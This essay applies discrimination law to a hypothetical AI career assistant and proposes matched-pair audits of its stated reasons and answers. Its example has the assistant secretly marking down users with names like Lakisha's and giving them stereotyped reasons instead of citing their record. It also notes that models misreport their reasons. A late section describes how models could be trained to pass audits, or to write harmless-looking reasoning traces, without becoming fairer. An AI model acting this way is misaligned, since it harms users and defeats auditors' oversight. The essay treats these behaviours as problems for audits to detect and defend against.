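In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back without a majority opinion. Four justices, led by Justice Brennan, thought Hopkins had to prove only that her sex had played a motivating part in the firm's decision. The firm could then avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. The four justices compared her case to an object pushed by two forces, either of which could have moved it alone. Neither force is a but-for cause, because the object would have moved without it, but concluding that nothing caused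 the movement would be absurd.

Justice O'Connor, who agreed with the result, thought an employer breaks the law only if a forbidden factor was a but-for cause of its decision. But she accepted that an employer that relied substantially on such a factor should have to prove it made no difference.

Justice Brennan also insisted that the firm show what it would have done, not just what it could have justified. Similarly, to show that a name made no difference, a developer has to show that the assistant would have said yes to a record of 75. Showing that the record deserves a yes isn't enough. This is much easier for a developer than it was for Price Waterhouse, because the developer can run matched pairs. In 1990 the trial judge found that the firm had not proved its case and ordered it to make Hopkins a partner.

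Price Waterhouse also argued that many of the offending remarks came from partners who supported Hopkins. The four justices rejected this argument because the firm's Policy Board read the comments as well as counting the votes, so a stereotyped remark in a favourable review could still lower the Board's opinion of her. The assistant's yes to Lakisha also came with stereotyped remarks. They may have no effect if only she reads them, but they could count against her if she pasted the reply into a message to her manager.

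The four justices' definition of a motivating factor is harder to apply to an assistant. They imagined asking the employer for its reasons at the moment of decision and getting a truthful answer. If one of those reasons would be that the candidate was a woman, her sex was a motivating factor. Models often can't or don't report their reasons accurately, so it is safer to define a motivating factor by what changes when the name changes, as in the example.

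### What Congress changed in 1991

Under *Price Waterhouse*, an employer that proved the same-decision defence had broken no law, however bad its reasons. Congress rejected that result in 1991 by amending *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. The amendment added the motivating-factor rule that Justice Thomas relied on in *Ames*, under which an employer breaks the law "even though other factors also motivated the practice". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, publishes the amended text.

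The same-decision defence survives, but it only limits what a court can order. If the employer proves it, the court may still:

- declare that the employer broke the law
- order the employer to stop
- make the employer pay legal fees and costs directly attributable to this claim

The court can't award damages or back pay, or order the employer to hire, promote or reinstate the worker.

In a case published by Justia, a jury found that discrimination had motivated an employer, Riverview, to lay off a worker, Sheppard, but that Riverview would have laid Sheppard off anyway for legitimate reasons. Before 1991, those findings would have cleared Riverview. Under the law since then, Sheppard could still seek a declaration, certain court orders, and legal fees.

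Title VII also forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different pass marks, because of race or sex. An employer that took 6 points off women's test scores would break this rule for all three users in the table, since the rule applies whether or not anyone's result changes. The rule doesn't cover an assistant's advice, but it shows Congress has been willing to prohibit the deduction itself.

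### Where the result must change

The U.S. Supreme Court has mostly required but-for cause outside Title VII, which bans discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009), the Court held that workers alleging age discrimination must prove that they would have been treated differently but for their age. The employer never has to prove that it would have made the same decision. Law professor Deborah Widiss explains in *Proving Discrimination by the Text* (2021) that the majority relied on dictionary definitions of "because" and on the fact that Congress had not added a motivating-factor rule to the age discrimination law when it amended Title VII.

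*University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) applied the same test to workers whose employers punish them for complaining about discrimination. Title VII bans such punishment, but in a separate section that the 1991 rule doesn't mention. The majority also worried that an employee who expected to be fired for poor work might make an unfounded complaint to protect their job, much as the Court had worried about Doyle.

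The wording mattered again in *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). The entrepreneur Byron Allen said Comcast had refused to carry his seven television networks because of race, while Comcast cited a lack of demand and limited bandwidth. Allen's company sued under an 1866 law that gives everyone the "same right" to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the test under those words is what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white. If Comcast would have refused a white owner too, Allen had the same right as a white citizen.

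In *Texas v. Lesage* (1999), a white applicant named François Lesage sued after the University of Texas rejected him from a doctoral programme in counselling psychology that considered race in admissions. The programme had 223 applicants for about 20 places, and 73 of them had both better college grades and better test scores than Lesage. The university said it would have rejected him even if it had ignored race. An appeals court ruled that he could still sue because he had been unable to compete on an equal footing. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed about damages, holding that if the university would have rejected him anyway, he had no injury for a court to compensate.

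The Court added that someone who wants to stop a continuing race-conscious programme doesn't have to show that he would otherwise have got a place, only that the programme puts him on an unequal footing. Under this reasoning, a user at 55 could object to the deduction's continued use if a public university were using it, but she could not collect damages for the answer she had already received.

These rules differ partly because Congress used different words in different statutes, and partly because judges look backwards in some cases and forwards in others. Widiss thinks the choice between the two tests matters less than people suppose, because but-for cause is easier to prove than they think. Judges often confuse it with sole cause, which Congress rejected in 1964 when opponents of the Civil Rights Act tried to add the word "solely". Senator Clifford Case said at the time that he knew of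 no one who had ever acted from a single cause.

That may be right about lawsuits, since people rarely sue unless they have lost something. But the choice matters a lot in the example, where identity is a motivating factor for every user with a name like Lakisha's and a but-for cause for only 12% of them.

### But for the name, what would have changed?

The but-for test also depends on what counts as the result. Lakisha's name could be a but-for cause of the remark about seeming supportive even if it was not a but-for cause of her yes. For the user at 75, it was a but-for cause of a score of 69.

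The majority in *Comcast* did not decide whether the 1866 law protects the process of making a contract as well as the outcome. The company argued that the law protects only the final decision. Justice Ginsburg disagreed in a separate opinion. She imagined a lender that asked white borrowers for one reference letter and Black borrowers for five. If a Black borrower supplied all five and got the loan, her race would not have changed the decision, but it would have been a but-for cause of the four extra letters. The majority said only that a plaintiff must first identify the right she lost and then prove that race caused the loss.

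Two weeks later, in *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), the Supreme Court considered a law that requires personnel decisions about federal employees to be "free from" age discrimination. Justice Alito's opinion uses an example very like the one above. An employer scores a 35-year-old at 90 and a 55-year-old at 85 for a promotion, then takes 5 points off the older candidate for age. The younger candidate wins 90 to 80, but would have won anyway, 90 to 85. The employer still broke the law, because age was a but-for cause of the lost points. Widiss notes that a worker can get full remedies under this law only if age also changed the outcome.

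*Babb* is probably the best legal comparison for the user at 75, although she got the answer she wanted and the 55-year-old did not. Under *Babb*, a court doesn't have to choose between the two tests, because it applies the but-for test to the treatment when deciding whether there was a violation, and to the outcome when deciding on the remedy.

### When a bad reason is enough

In administrative law, a court can overturn a federal agency's decision because the agency gave a bad reason for it, even if the agency was entitled to make that decision. The classic case is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, was overseeing the reorganisation of a utility company whose managers had bought shares in it during the process. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders because it believed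 earlier court decisions forbade this. The Supreme Court thought the SEC had misread those decisions. The SEC might have had good policy reasons for refusing, but the Court would judge the order only on the reason the SEC had given. Congress had entrusted the choice to the SEC, and a court that supplied a better reason would be making the choice itself.

The case went back to the SEC, which reached the same result but this time relied on its own experience of reorganisations. The Supreme Court upheld the second decision in 1947, although the first had been unlawful.

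*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned an insincere reason. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution and the census law allowed the question. But the records showed that Ross had wanted it since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. Five justices concluded that the stated reason was "contrived" and sent the matter back. With the printing deadline close, the government dropped the question. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

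These two cases come closest to the idea that Lakisha's reply could be unacceptable even though its answer was right. They depend on the fact that agencies exercise public power and must account for how they use it, which is not true of an assistant giving career advice. A developer could still use the Court's remedy, which did not require the SEC to reach a different result. Lakisha likewise needs a better reason for the same answer.

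### The user at 75

People who think only the answer matters should say that the user at 75 has no complaint so far. They should still want the developer to remove the deduction, for the sake of users between 60 and 66. They also have some reason to worry about her, because the deduction has shrunk her margin above the threshold from 15 points to 9. If she later mentions a career break and the assistant takes off 10 points for it, she will fall to 59 and the assistant will tell her not to apply. Without the first deduction, she would still have 65.

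People who want reasons to fit the listener would find it hard to defend the deduction as tailoring. It doesn't help her understand the advice, and the assistant could hardly tell her that it had marked her down for her name. But they have no objection to the reply itself if it explains the yes well, in terms of what she has done. They would, however, object to Lakisha's explanation even if the assistant had taken no points off for her name.

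Someone who thinks unequal reasons are wrong in themselves will say that the assistant treated the users at 75 and 63 equally badly, though only the second suffered for it. On Eidelson's version of this view, the assistant wronged the user at 75 by failing to judge her by her own record, even if nobody ever sees the score. Hellman's version depends on what an act expresses, so it gives much less reason to object to a hidden score that left no trace in the reply.

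To people who treat unequal reasons as a warning sign, the user at 75 is valuable mainly as evidence. If an auditor finds that her name lowered her score by 6 points, and that other users' names lower theirs by the same amount, the auditor can work out, without testing any borderline records, that 12% of answers flip. This inference depends on the deduction being constant. An assistant might rely more on names when a record is unclear, in which case a 6-point gap at 75 would understate the problem at 63.

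### Separating the violation from the remedy

Congress's 1991 approach lets people who hold these four views agree on more than one might expect. A developer that followed it would treat the deduction as a fault wherever it occurred and fix it for everyone. It would also correct the answer for the user at 63, and compensate her if she had lost something by following it. The user at 75 would get neither, because her answer was already right, and the user at 55 would still be told not to apply.

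People who care only about outcomes can accept this because compensation goes only to those who lost something. Those who think the assistant wronged the user at 75 get an acknowledgement of the wrong, and those worried about a hidden basis get the deduction removed before it changes more answers. People who favour tailoring would set one condition, that the developer not count every difference in reasons as a fault. Replies that mention Greg's nerves and Lakisha's doubts should pass, because Greg and Lakisha each raised the subject themselves.

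The approach has a practical weakness in court, because a worker who can win only a declaration has little reason to spend years on a lawsuit. It therefore matters that Congress kept legal fees on the list. Users of an assistant are even less likely to complain, since the user at 75 doesn't know that she lost 6 points. The four groups would probably also disagree about whether to tell her. On the outcome view, telling her might only upset her over something that didn't change her answer, whereas someone who thinks she was wronged will say that she should at least be told.

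## Who must explain a difference, and how an audit could run

Lakisha can't compare her reply with Greg's or see the instructions the assistant was following. The deployer, which is the company that offers the assistant to users, can do both, whether it built the model or rents it from a developer. Lakisha will almost certainly fail if she has to prove why the reasons differed, but a deployer with that burden will at least need to run some tests.

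Workers have the same difficulty with employers. Kogovšek Šalamon (2026), vice-president of Slovenia's Constitutional Court, lists opaque company policies and employers' frequent use of pretexts among the barriers to proving discrimination. European lawmakers responded by changing who has to prove what.

### When the burden moves

Under the *McDonnell Douglas* method, once a US worker makes a prima facie case, the employer must produce evidence of a legitimate reason, but the worker still has to convince the court that the employer discriminated. European Union law shifts the burden of persuasion itself. Under Article 8 of the Race Equality Directive (2000/43), once someone establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side has to prove there was none. Section 136 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010* works much the same way.

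The two rules give different results when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a judge finds it equally likely that an employer rejected a woman because of her sex or because of her poor references. She loses in a US court because she hasn't shown that discrimination is the more likely explanation. She wins in a European court, provided she first established enough facts to shift the burden of proof to the employer.

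In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021), the UK Supreme Court explained that the burden of proof shifts to the employer because the employer holds the information about its own reasons. But it would be unfair to make an employer disprove a bare accusation, so the worker must first offer evidence. Mr Efobi, a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 management and IT jobs at Royal Mail. Royal Mail's only witnesses were two managers who had not rejected him themselves but could describe how recruiters probably reasoned.

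He still lost. Even proof that a white candidate had got one of the jobs would not have shifted the burden of proof to Royal Mail, because a difference in race and a difference in treatment show only that discrimination is possible. The court added that if he had got past that stage, Royal Mail might have had difficulty defending the claim without the missing witnesses.

Once the burden of proof shifts to an employer, it must show that the protected characteristic played no part in its reasons, but not that those reasons were good. The court cited an earlier case in which a manager accused of racism turned out to be abrupt with all his subordinates, so the burden never shifted to the employer. Similarly, if an assistant told every user that they seemed supportive, its advice would be poor, but Lakisha could not call it discriminatory.

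### Unexplained pay and a closed file

The European rule grew out of a dispute about pay at the Danish company Danfoss, which paid individual supplements for mobility, training and length of service on top of basic wages. No woman could tell why she earned less than a man doing the same work. A union acting for two women could show only that men in their wage groups earned more on average. *Proving Discrimination*, Dawson's guide to the European cases, gives the difference as 6.85%.

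In 1989 the Court of Justice held that an employer with a totally opaque pay system must prove that the system isn't discriminatory if a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. A Czech government summary, Úřad vlády ČR's *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*, sets out this rule.

The Court also held that whether Danfoss could defend "mobility" as a criterion depended on what it meant. If it meant adapting to changing hours and workplaces, Danfoss could defend it by showing that the work required this. If it meant the quality of someone's work and women regularly scored lower, Danfoss could not defend it, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. A vague criterion such as "mobility" or "supportive" therefore needs a definition before anyone can judge whether it is fair.

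Galina Meister, a Russian systems engineer born in 1961, applied twice to work as an experienced software developer at Speech Design, a German company. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She asked for the file of whoever got the job, to show that she was better qualified. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she had no right to this information (*Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH*, 2012). But the German court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts suggesting discrimination, and could also consider that the company did not dispute her expertise.

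A case about the Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ, which Dawson also describes, is closer to Lakisha's in one respect. In districts where most residents were Roma, CHEZ put meters six or seven metres up instead of the usual 1.7, citing damage and illegal connections. It had said in other cases that Roma people were mostly responsible. The Court held that such remarks could suggest the practice rested on ethnic stereotypes, and so help shift the burden of proof. CHEZ's failure to produce evidence of the damage, which it called common knowledge, could also count against it. A generalisation that a company states openly can therefore be evidence against it, even before anyone knows how much it influenced the decision.

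### Whether a deployer should carry the burden

Lakisha knows even less than the women at Danfoss, who could compare average wages. The deployer can send the same message under many names, and it probably knows which instructions and stored memories the model received.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about disparate impact in US law in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. A worker who challenges a useful hiring system usually has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Because many models can be equally accurate but select different people, Black and colleagues would instead ask what reasonable steps the company took to find a fairer one. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the obstacles a claimant faces when the duty stays with her. She may not be able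 to afford to train a comparable model, and the developer may withhold its data or model as trade secrets. Running matched pairs is far cheaper than training models, so asking a deployer to run them is a modest demand.

One objection is that European law already required Danfoss to pay women and men equally, whereas no law expressly gives Lakisha a right to reasons as good as Greg's. This is a good argument against making the deployer pay damages whenever it can't explain a difference, but a much weaker one against an audit, where an unexplained difference leads to repairs and more tests.

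The deployer may also not know the explanation. A small careers company that rents a model can't inspect its internal numbers, and even the developer may not understand them. But the company can still run matched pairs through its own product, and it doesn't need to discover a motive. Dawson gives the example of employers who let women leave early to avoid the crush at closing time, which was discrimination even though the employers meant well.

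Under the European rules, a claimant must first prove facts from which a court could infer discrimination. Lord Davies of Oldham (2001) pointed this out for the UK government when the rules were new, in answer to the objection that defendants would have to prove their innocence. Some may feel the same about deployers, and an audit can impose the same condition by requiring more than one odd pair of replies before a deployer must explain a difference.

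The requirement to show that identity played no part is harder to transfer. If Lakisha says she worries about being the only Black woman on the leadership team, a good reply will address that worry, so her identity will play a part. A deployer should therefore be able to defend a difference by showing that it answers a need the user stated. With that exception, the burden of persuasion in an audit should move to the deployer, because otherwise deployers benefit from never checking for differences.

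### What existing audits measure

Most hiring audits compare results. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish how often the tools select people of each race and gender. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues note in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) that the law doesn't require employers to do anything about a gap, and that only 19 audits appeared in its first six months.

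Gaebler and colleagues ran a stronger test with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each, with names and pronouns suggesting a man or woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Eight models rated the applications from 1 to 5. They generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants moderately higher than White applicants. In the main test, the models also wrote a summary of each applicant's qualifications, but the researchers requested the summaries in order to improve the ratings and analysed only the overall hiring score. Comparing the summaries might have shown whether the models also described the same application differently when the name and pronouns changed.

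In May 2026, the consultancy re:cinq ran an audit that did examine justifications. According to its *Methodology*, re:cinq changed one detail of a CV at a time, such as the name, country or school, and ran each version five times for each of 17 job descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled the models' reasoning as justified, biased or mixed, and quoted the words that suggested bias so readers could check them.

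The labels were unstable. In 1,996 cases, the judge assessed both the first of the five runs and a different run whose score was the most typical, and it reached different verdicts in 922 of them (46%). The judge called 65% of the first runs biased and 34% justified, against 50% and 49% of the typical runs. Unrelated verdicts in those proportions would agree about 49% of the time (0.65 × 0.50 + 0.34 × 0.49), and the actual verdicts agreed only 54% of the time. A verdict on one run was therefore almost useless for predicting the verdict on another. We can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the judge and how much from models changing their justifications between runs.

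Other choices make the labels hard to interpret. The judge received the average effect on the score before it assessed the wording, which could have influenced its labels. Its own output was also among the responses it judged. And re:cinq used only one name for each kind of candidate, which is too few to show a group effect.

### Step 1: run the pairs and sort the reasons

The five-step standard below is this report's proposal, not an existing legal or industry rule. It keeps re:cinq's focus on justifications but adds placebo pairs, and it follows European law in putting the facts first and the deployer's explanation second.

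An auditor writes 1,000 career questions like Greg's and Lakisha's, each describing a record strong enough for the answer to be yes. The auditor sends each question to the assistant as two pairs. The identity pair uses one name like Greg's and one like Lakisha's. The placebo pair uses two names like Greg's for half the questions and two like Lakisha's for the rest. The auditor draws on many names of each kind.

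Coders then sort the main reason in each reply into one of four categories, without seeing the names:

- merit facts, such as "You have led two projects"
- declared needs, meaning something the user asked for or said they were worried about
- guessed traits, such as "You seem supportive"
- group generalisations, which apply to the user only as a member of a group, such as the remark that firms want more varied leadership

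Greg's reason is a merit fact. Lakisha gets a group generalisation and a guessed trait, and the coders treat whichever comes first as the main reason. They count a pair as different only if its two main reasons belong to different categories, so rewording alone doesn't count. This rule misses some real differences, such as five merit facts for Greg and three for Lakisha, which the auditor has to count separately.

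Coders will make mistakes, as re:cinq's judge may have done. If they make them equally often in both kinds of pair, the mistakes will tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. Two people should code a sample independently so the auditor knows how often they disagree.

### Step 2: compare the pairs and ask for an explanation

In this invented example, the reasons differ in category in 80 of the 1,000 placebo pairs (8%) and 140 of the 1,000 identity pairs (14%), an excess of 6 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000 + 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.39 points. The 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.3 to 8.7 points.

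Because the whole interval is above zero, the deployer has to explain the difference. With only 100 pairs of each kind, the same percentages would give an interval from −2.6 to 14.6, which includes zero, so the deployer would not have to explain it yet. The calculation assumes 1,000 different questions, not 20 questions repeated 50 times.

The auditor should also check which group the differences favor. Suppose that in 100 of the 140 differing identity pairs, only the user with a name like Greg's gets a merit fact, and in the other 40, only the user with a name like Lakisha's does. Users with names like Lakisha's then get merit facts for 60 fewer questions in every 1,000.

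This second figure matters because the excess can hide a real gap. For a single question, let *p* be the chance that someone with a name like Greg gets a merit fact, and *q* the chance for someone with a name like Lakisha. Suppose anyone who doesn't get a merit fact gets a guessed trait.

- An identity pair differs with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).
- A placebo pair differs, on average over the two kinds of name, with probability *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*).
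- Subtracting the second from the first leaves (*p* − *q*)².

If *p* is 50% and *q* is 40%, Lakisha is 10 points less likely to hear about her record, but the excess is only 1 point. The deployer should therefore have to explain a significant gap in either figure. The threshold for significance should be slightly stricter to allow for testing twice.

The deployer's explanation has to be specific enough to test. "The assistant adapts to context" would not be enough, because the context was identical apart from the name. The auditor could test a claim that the deployer instructs the assistant to mention employers' diversity schemes to anyone who might qualify. If the deployer refuses to show the instructions, the auditor can count the refusal against it, as the German court could in Meister's case.

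### Step 3: test the explanation

The auditor first swaps the reasons. Without seeing names, raters read Lakisha's record with Greg's reason and Greg's record with Lakisha's. They judge whether each reason is true and whether it supports applying. Citing the two projects passes for both users, and "You seem supportive" fails for both. The scheme might explain the remark about varied leadership, but it can't explain why the assistant guessed at Lakisha's temperament or left out her projects.

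The auditor can use comparators to test the rest of the deployer's explanation by adding the same sentence to both messages, saying that the firm has a leadership scheme for people whose parents didn't go to university and that the user qualifies. If the explanation is right, the assistant should mention the scheme about equally often to both users. If it opens with the scheme in 40 of 100 replies to names like Lakisha's and 5 of 100 replies to names like Greg's, eligibility doesn't explain the difference.

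Finally, the auditor probes close cases by weakening the records to one project with mixed results and running 500 new identity pairs. Two possible results show what can happen:

- The assistant says yes to 62% of names like Greg's and 50% of names like Lakisha's. The gap is 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 18, so the name is changing answers.
- The assistant says yes to 62% and 61%. The interval runs from about −5 to 7 points, so the name may make no difference or may cost Lakisha's group 7 yeses in every 100.

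The second result doesn't prove that the answers are equal. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side would take about 4,500 pairs. If the auditor bore the burden of persuasion and had to prove that answers differed, the deployer could stop at 500 pairs and call the result reassuring. A deployer that must prove they don't differ has a reason to pay for the other 4,000.

### Steps 4 and 5: grade the finding and choose the remedy

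| Grade | What the tests show | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tailoring | The difference answers a need the user stated, and everyone still gets a reason that justifies the advice | Lakisha asks about being the only Black woman on the team, and the reply covers that as well as her projects | None |
| Identity as a motivating factor, same answer | Identity changes the kind of reason, but the answers stay the same | Greg hears about his projects and Lakisha about her temperament, and both get a yes even in close cases | Repair the reasons, run the pairs again and publish the results |
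| Identity as a but-for cause | Identity changes some answers | With one project and mixed results, Greg gets a yes and Lakisha a no | Repair the answers as well, tell the users affected and compensate those who lost by following bad advice |

Under the middle grade, the assistant's decision is the whole reply, so a name can be a motivating factor even if it changes only the reasons.

The first grade will rarely fit a test in which only a name changes, because neither user has stated a need the other hasn't. It is meant for tests in which the identity signal is something the user said. In the example, the deployer's explanation has failed, so the finding gets at least the middle grade. A 12-point gap in close cases would raise it to the highest grade.

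If the close cases remain unclear, the finding should stay in the middle grade and the deployer should keep testing. This is gentler on the deployer than European law, under which an employer that fails to prove its case loses. The gentler rule is justified because compensation makes sense only if someone's answer changed, but Lakisha deserves a better reason either way.

An Italian court has already combined remedies like these. The delivery platform Deliveroo scored its riders in Italy on reliability and participation and let those with the highest scores choose their shifts first, as IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* explains. In December 2020 the court found this system discriminatory. It ordered Deliveroo to change its algorithm, publicise the decision and pay €50,000, according to *Italy*, by the employers' organisation IOE.

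### Removing identity before the model answers

One possible repair is to keep irrelevant identity signals from reaching the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, built a method that works in three stages:

1. Software finds phrases such as "as a high school student", and a model judges whether removing each one would change the information needed to answer.
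2. A model removes the irrelevant phrases, and the assistant answers the neutral question.
3. If the deployer wants tailoring, a model adapts the style to the user. It then checks that the meaning hasn't changed and falls back on the neutral answer if it has.

The researchers tested the first two stages with 18 stated identities, three models and four sets of questions. They measured how far each identity's results were from the average for all 18, and report that the method reduced this distance by 66.3% on average. The reductions ranged from 45% on a test of refusing harmful requests to 89% on general knowledge, where most of the improvement came from a single model. The distances were often already small without the method. For Llama 3.3 on a test of common misconceptions, the average distance fell from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.15.

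Accuracy hardly changed. On that test, Llama scored 80.3% when the prompt contained no identity and 80.5% when the method removed one. Telling models not to use the user's identity was less reliable, and it made the differences 11% larger on the harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues did not test questions like Lakisha's. They used questions with objectively good or bad answers and deliberately left out recommendations. They also dealt only with identities that users state, so a signature or a stored name would need separate treatment, perhaps by withholding names from the model unless the task requires them. The researchers checked 500 examples by hand, and 98.8% of the rewritten questions matched human judgement. However, one mistake removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, and a similar mistake could delete the worry that Lakisha wanted to discuss.

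When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups changed little, and software could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. A deployer therefore can't assume that deleting names solves the problem. The result doesn't prove that the models were using the remaining clues, because the real applicants may have differed in their qualifications.

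After a repair, the auditor should repeat steps 1 to 3 with new questions. A good result would be 8.2% for identity pairs and 8% for placebo pairs, with everyone hearing about their record at least as often as Greg did before the repair.

### Passing the audit without becoming fairer

A developer could make the stated reasons match without changing what causes the answers. If it trains a model to name two projects in every reply, the excess may disappear while the assistant still says yes to 62% of borderline Gregs and 50% of borderline Lakishas. The audit would then have led the developer to remove a useful warning sign. Legal pressure could have the same effect on reasoning traces. Cen and colleagues mention that some people are considering disparate treatment claims because reasoning models seem to state their "intent". If traces became evidence in court, developers would have a motive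 to train models to write harmless-looking ones.

Auditors can reduce the risk by keeping their questions secret and asking developers not to train on the coders' labels. More importantly, they should test close cases in every audit, even when the reasons match. Unequal answers, like unequal reasons, should be grounds for asking the deployer for an explanation.

An assistant could pass even more easily by telling everyone "You seem well qualified", which avoids stereotyped reasons but doesn't help anyone prepare for an interview. To catch this, the auditor can count the merit facts in each reply and treat a fall in that number as a failed repair. The auditor should also include users who state a need, such as Greg's nerves about managing former colleagues, and mark the assistant down if it ignores that need.

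Explanations can differ in style and still have the same content. Zhang and colleagues used their third stage to write versions of the same answer at different reading levels for high school students and people with PhDs, and the two versions differed little in accuracy. Reading level is only one kind of tailoring, but the result suggests that a deployer can settle the content first and then adapt the explanation.

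### Auditing without recording users' race

Civil rights auditors often need to know who belongs to which group, and many users would rather not tell an AI company their race. Matched pairs largely avoid this problem because the users are invented and given names such as Greg and Lakisha. The auditor needs to know which race a model associates with each name, but doesn't need to know any real person's race.

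Finding real users who received a bad answer is harder. A deployer could rerun a user's request 20 times under her name and 20 times under each of several other names. If the answer is usually not to apply under her name but to go ahead under most of the others, the deployer should contact her. The deployer can do this without knowing or recording her race, but it has to keep and reuse private conversations, so it should ask for permission first.

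Rerunning won't work as well if the signal is a dialect, because rewriting a message in standard English may also change its meaning. To test for the effect of dialect, the deployer would probably need volunteers willing to say how they identify and to write their own questions.
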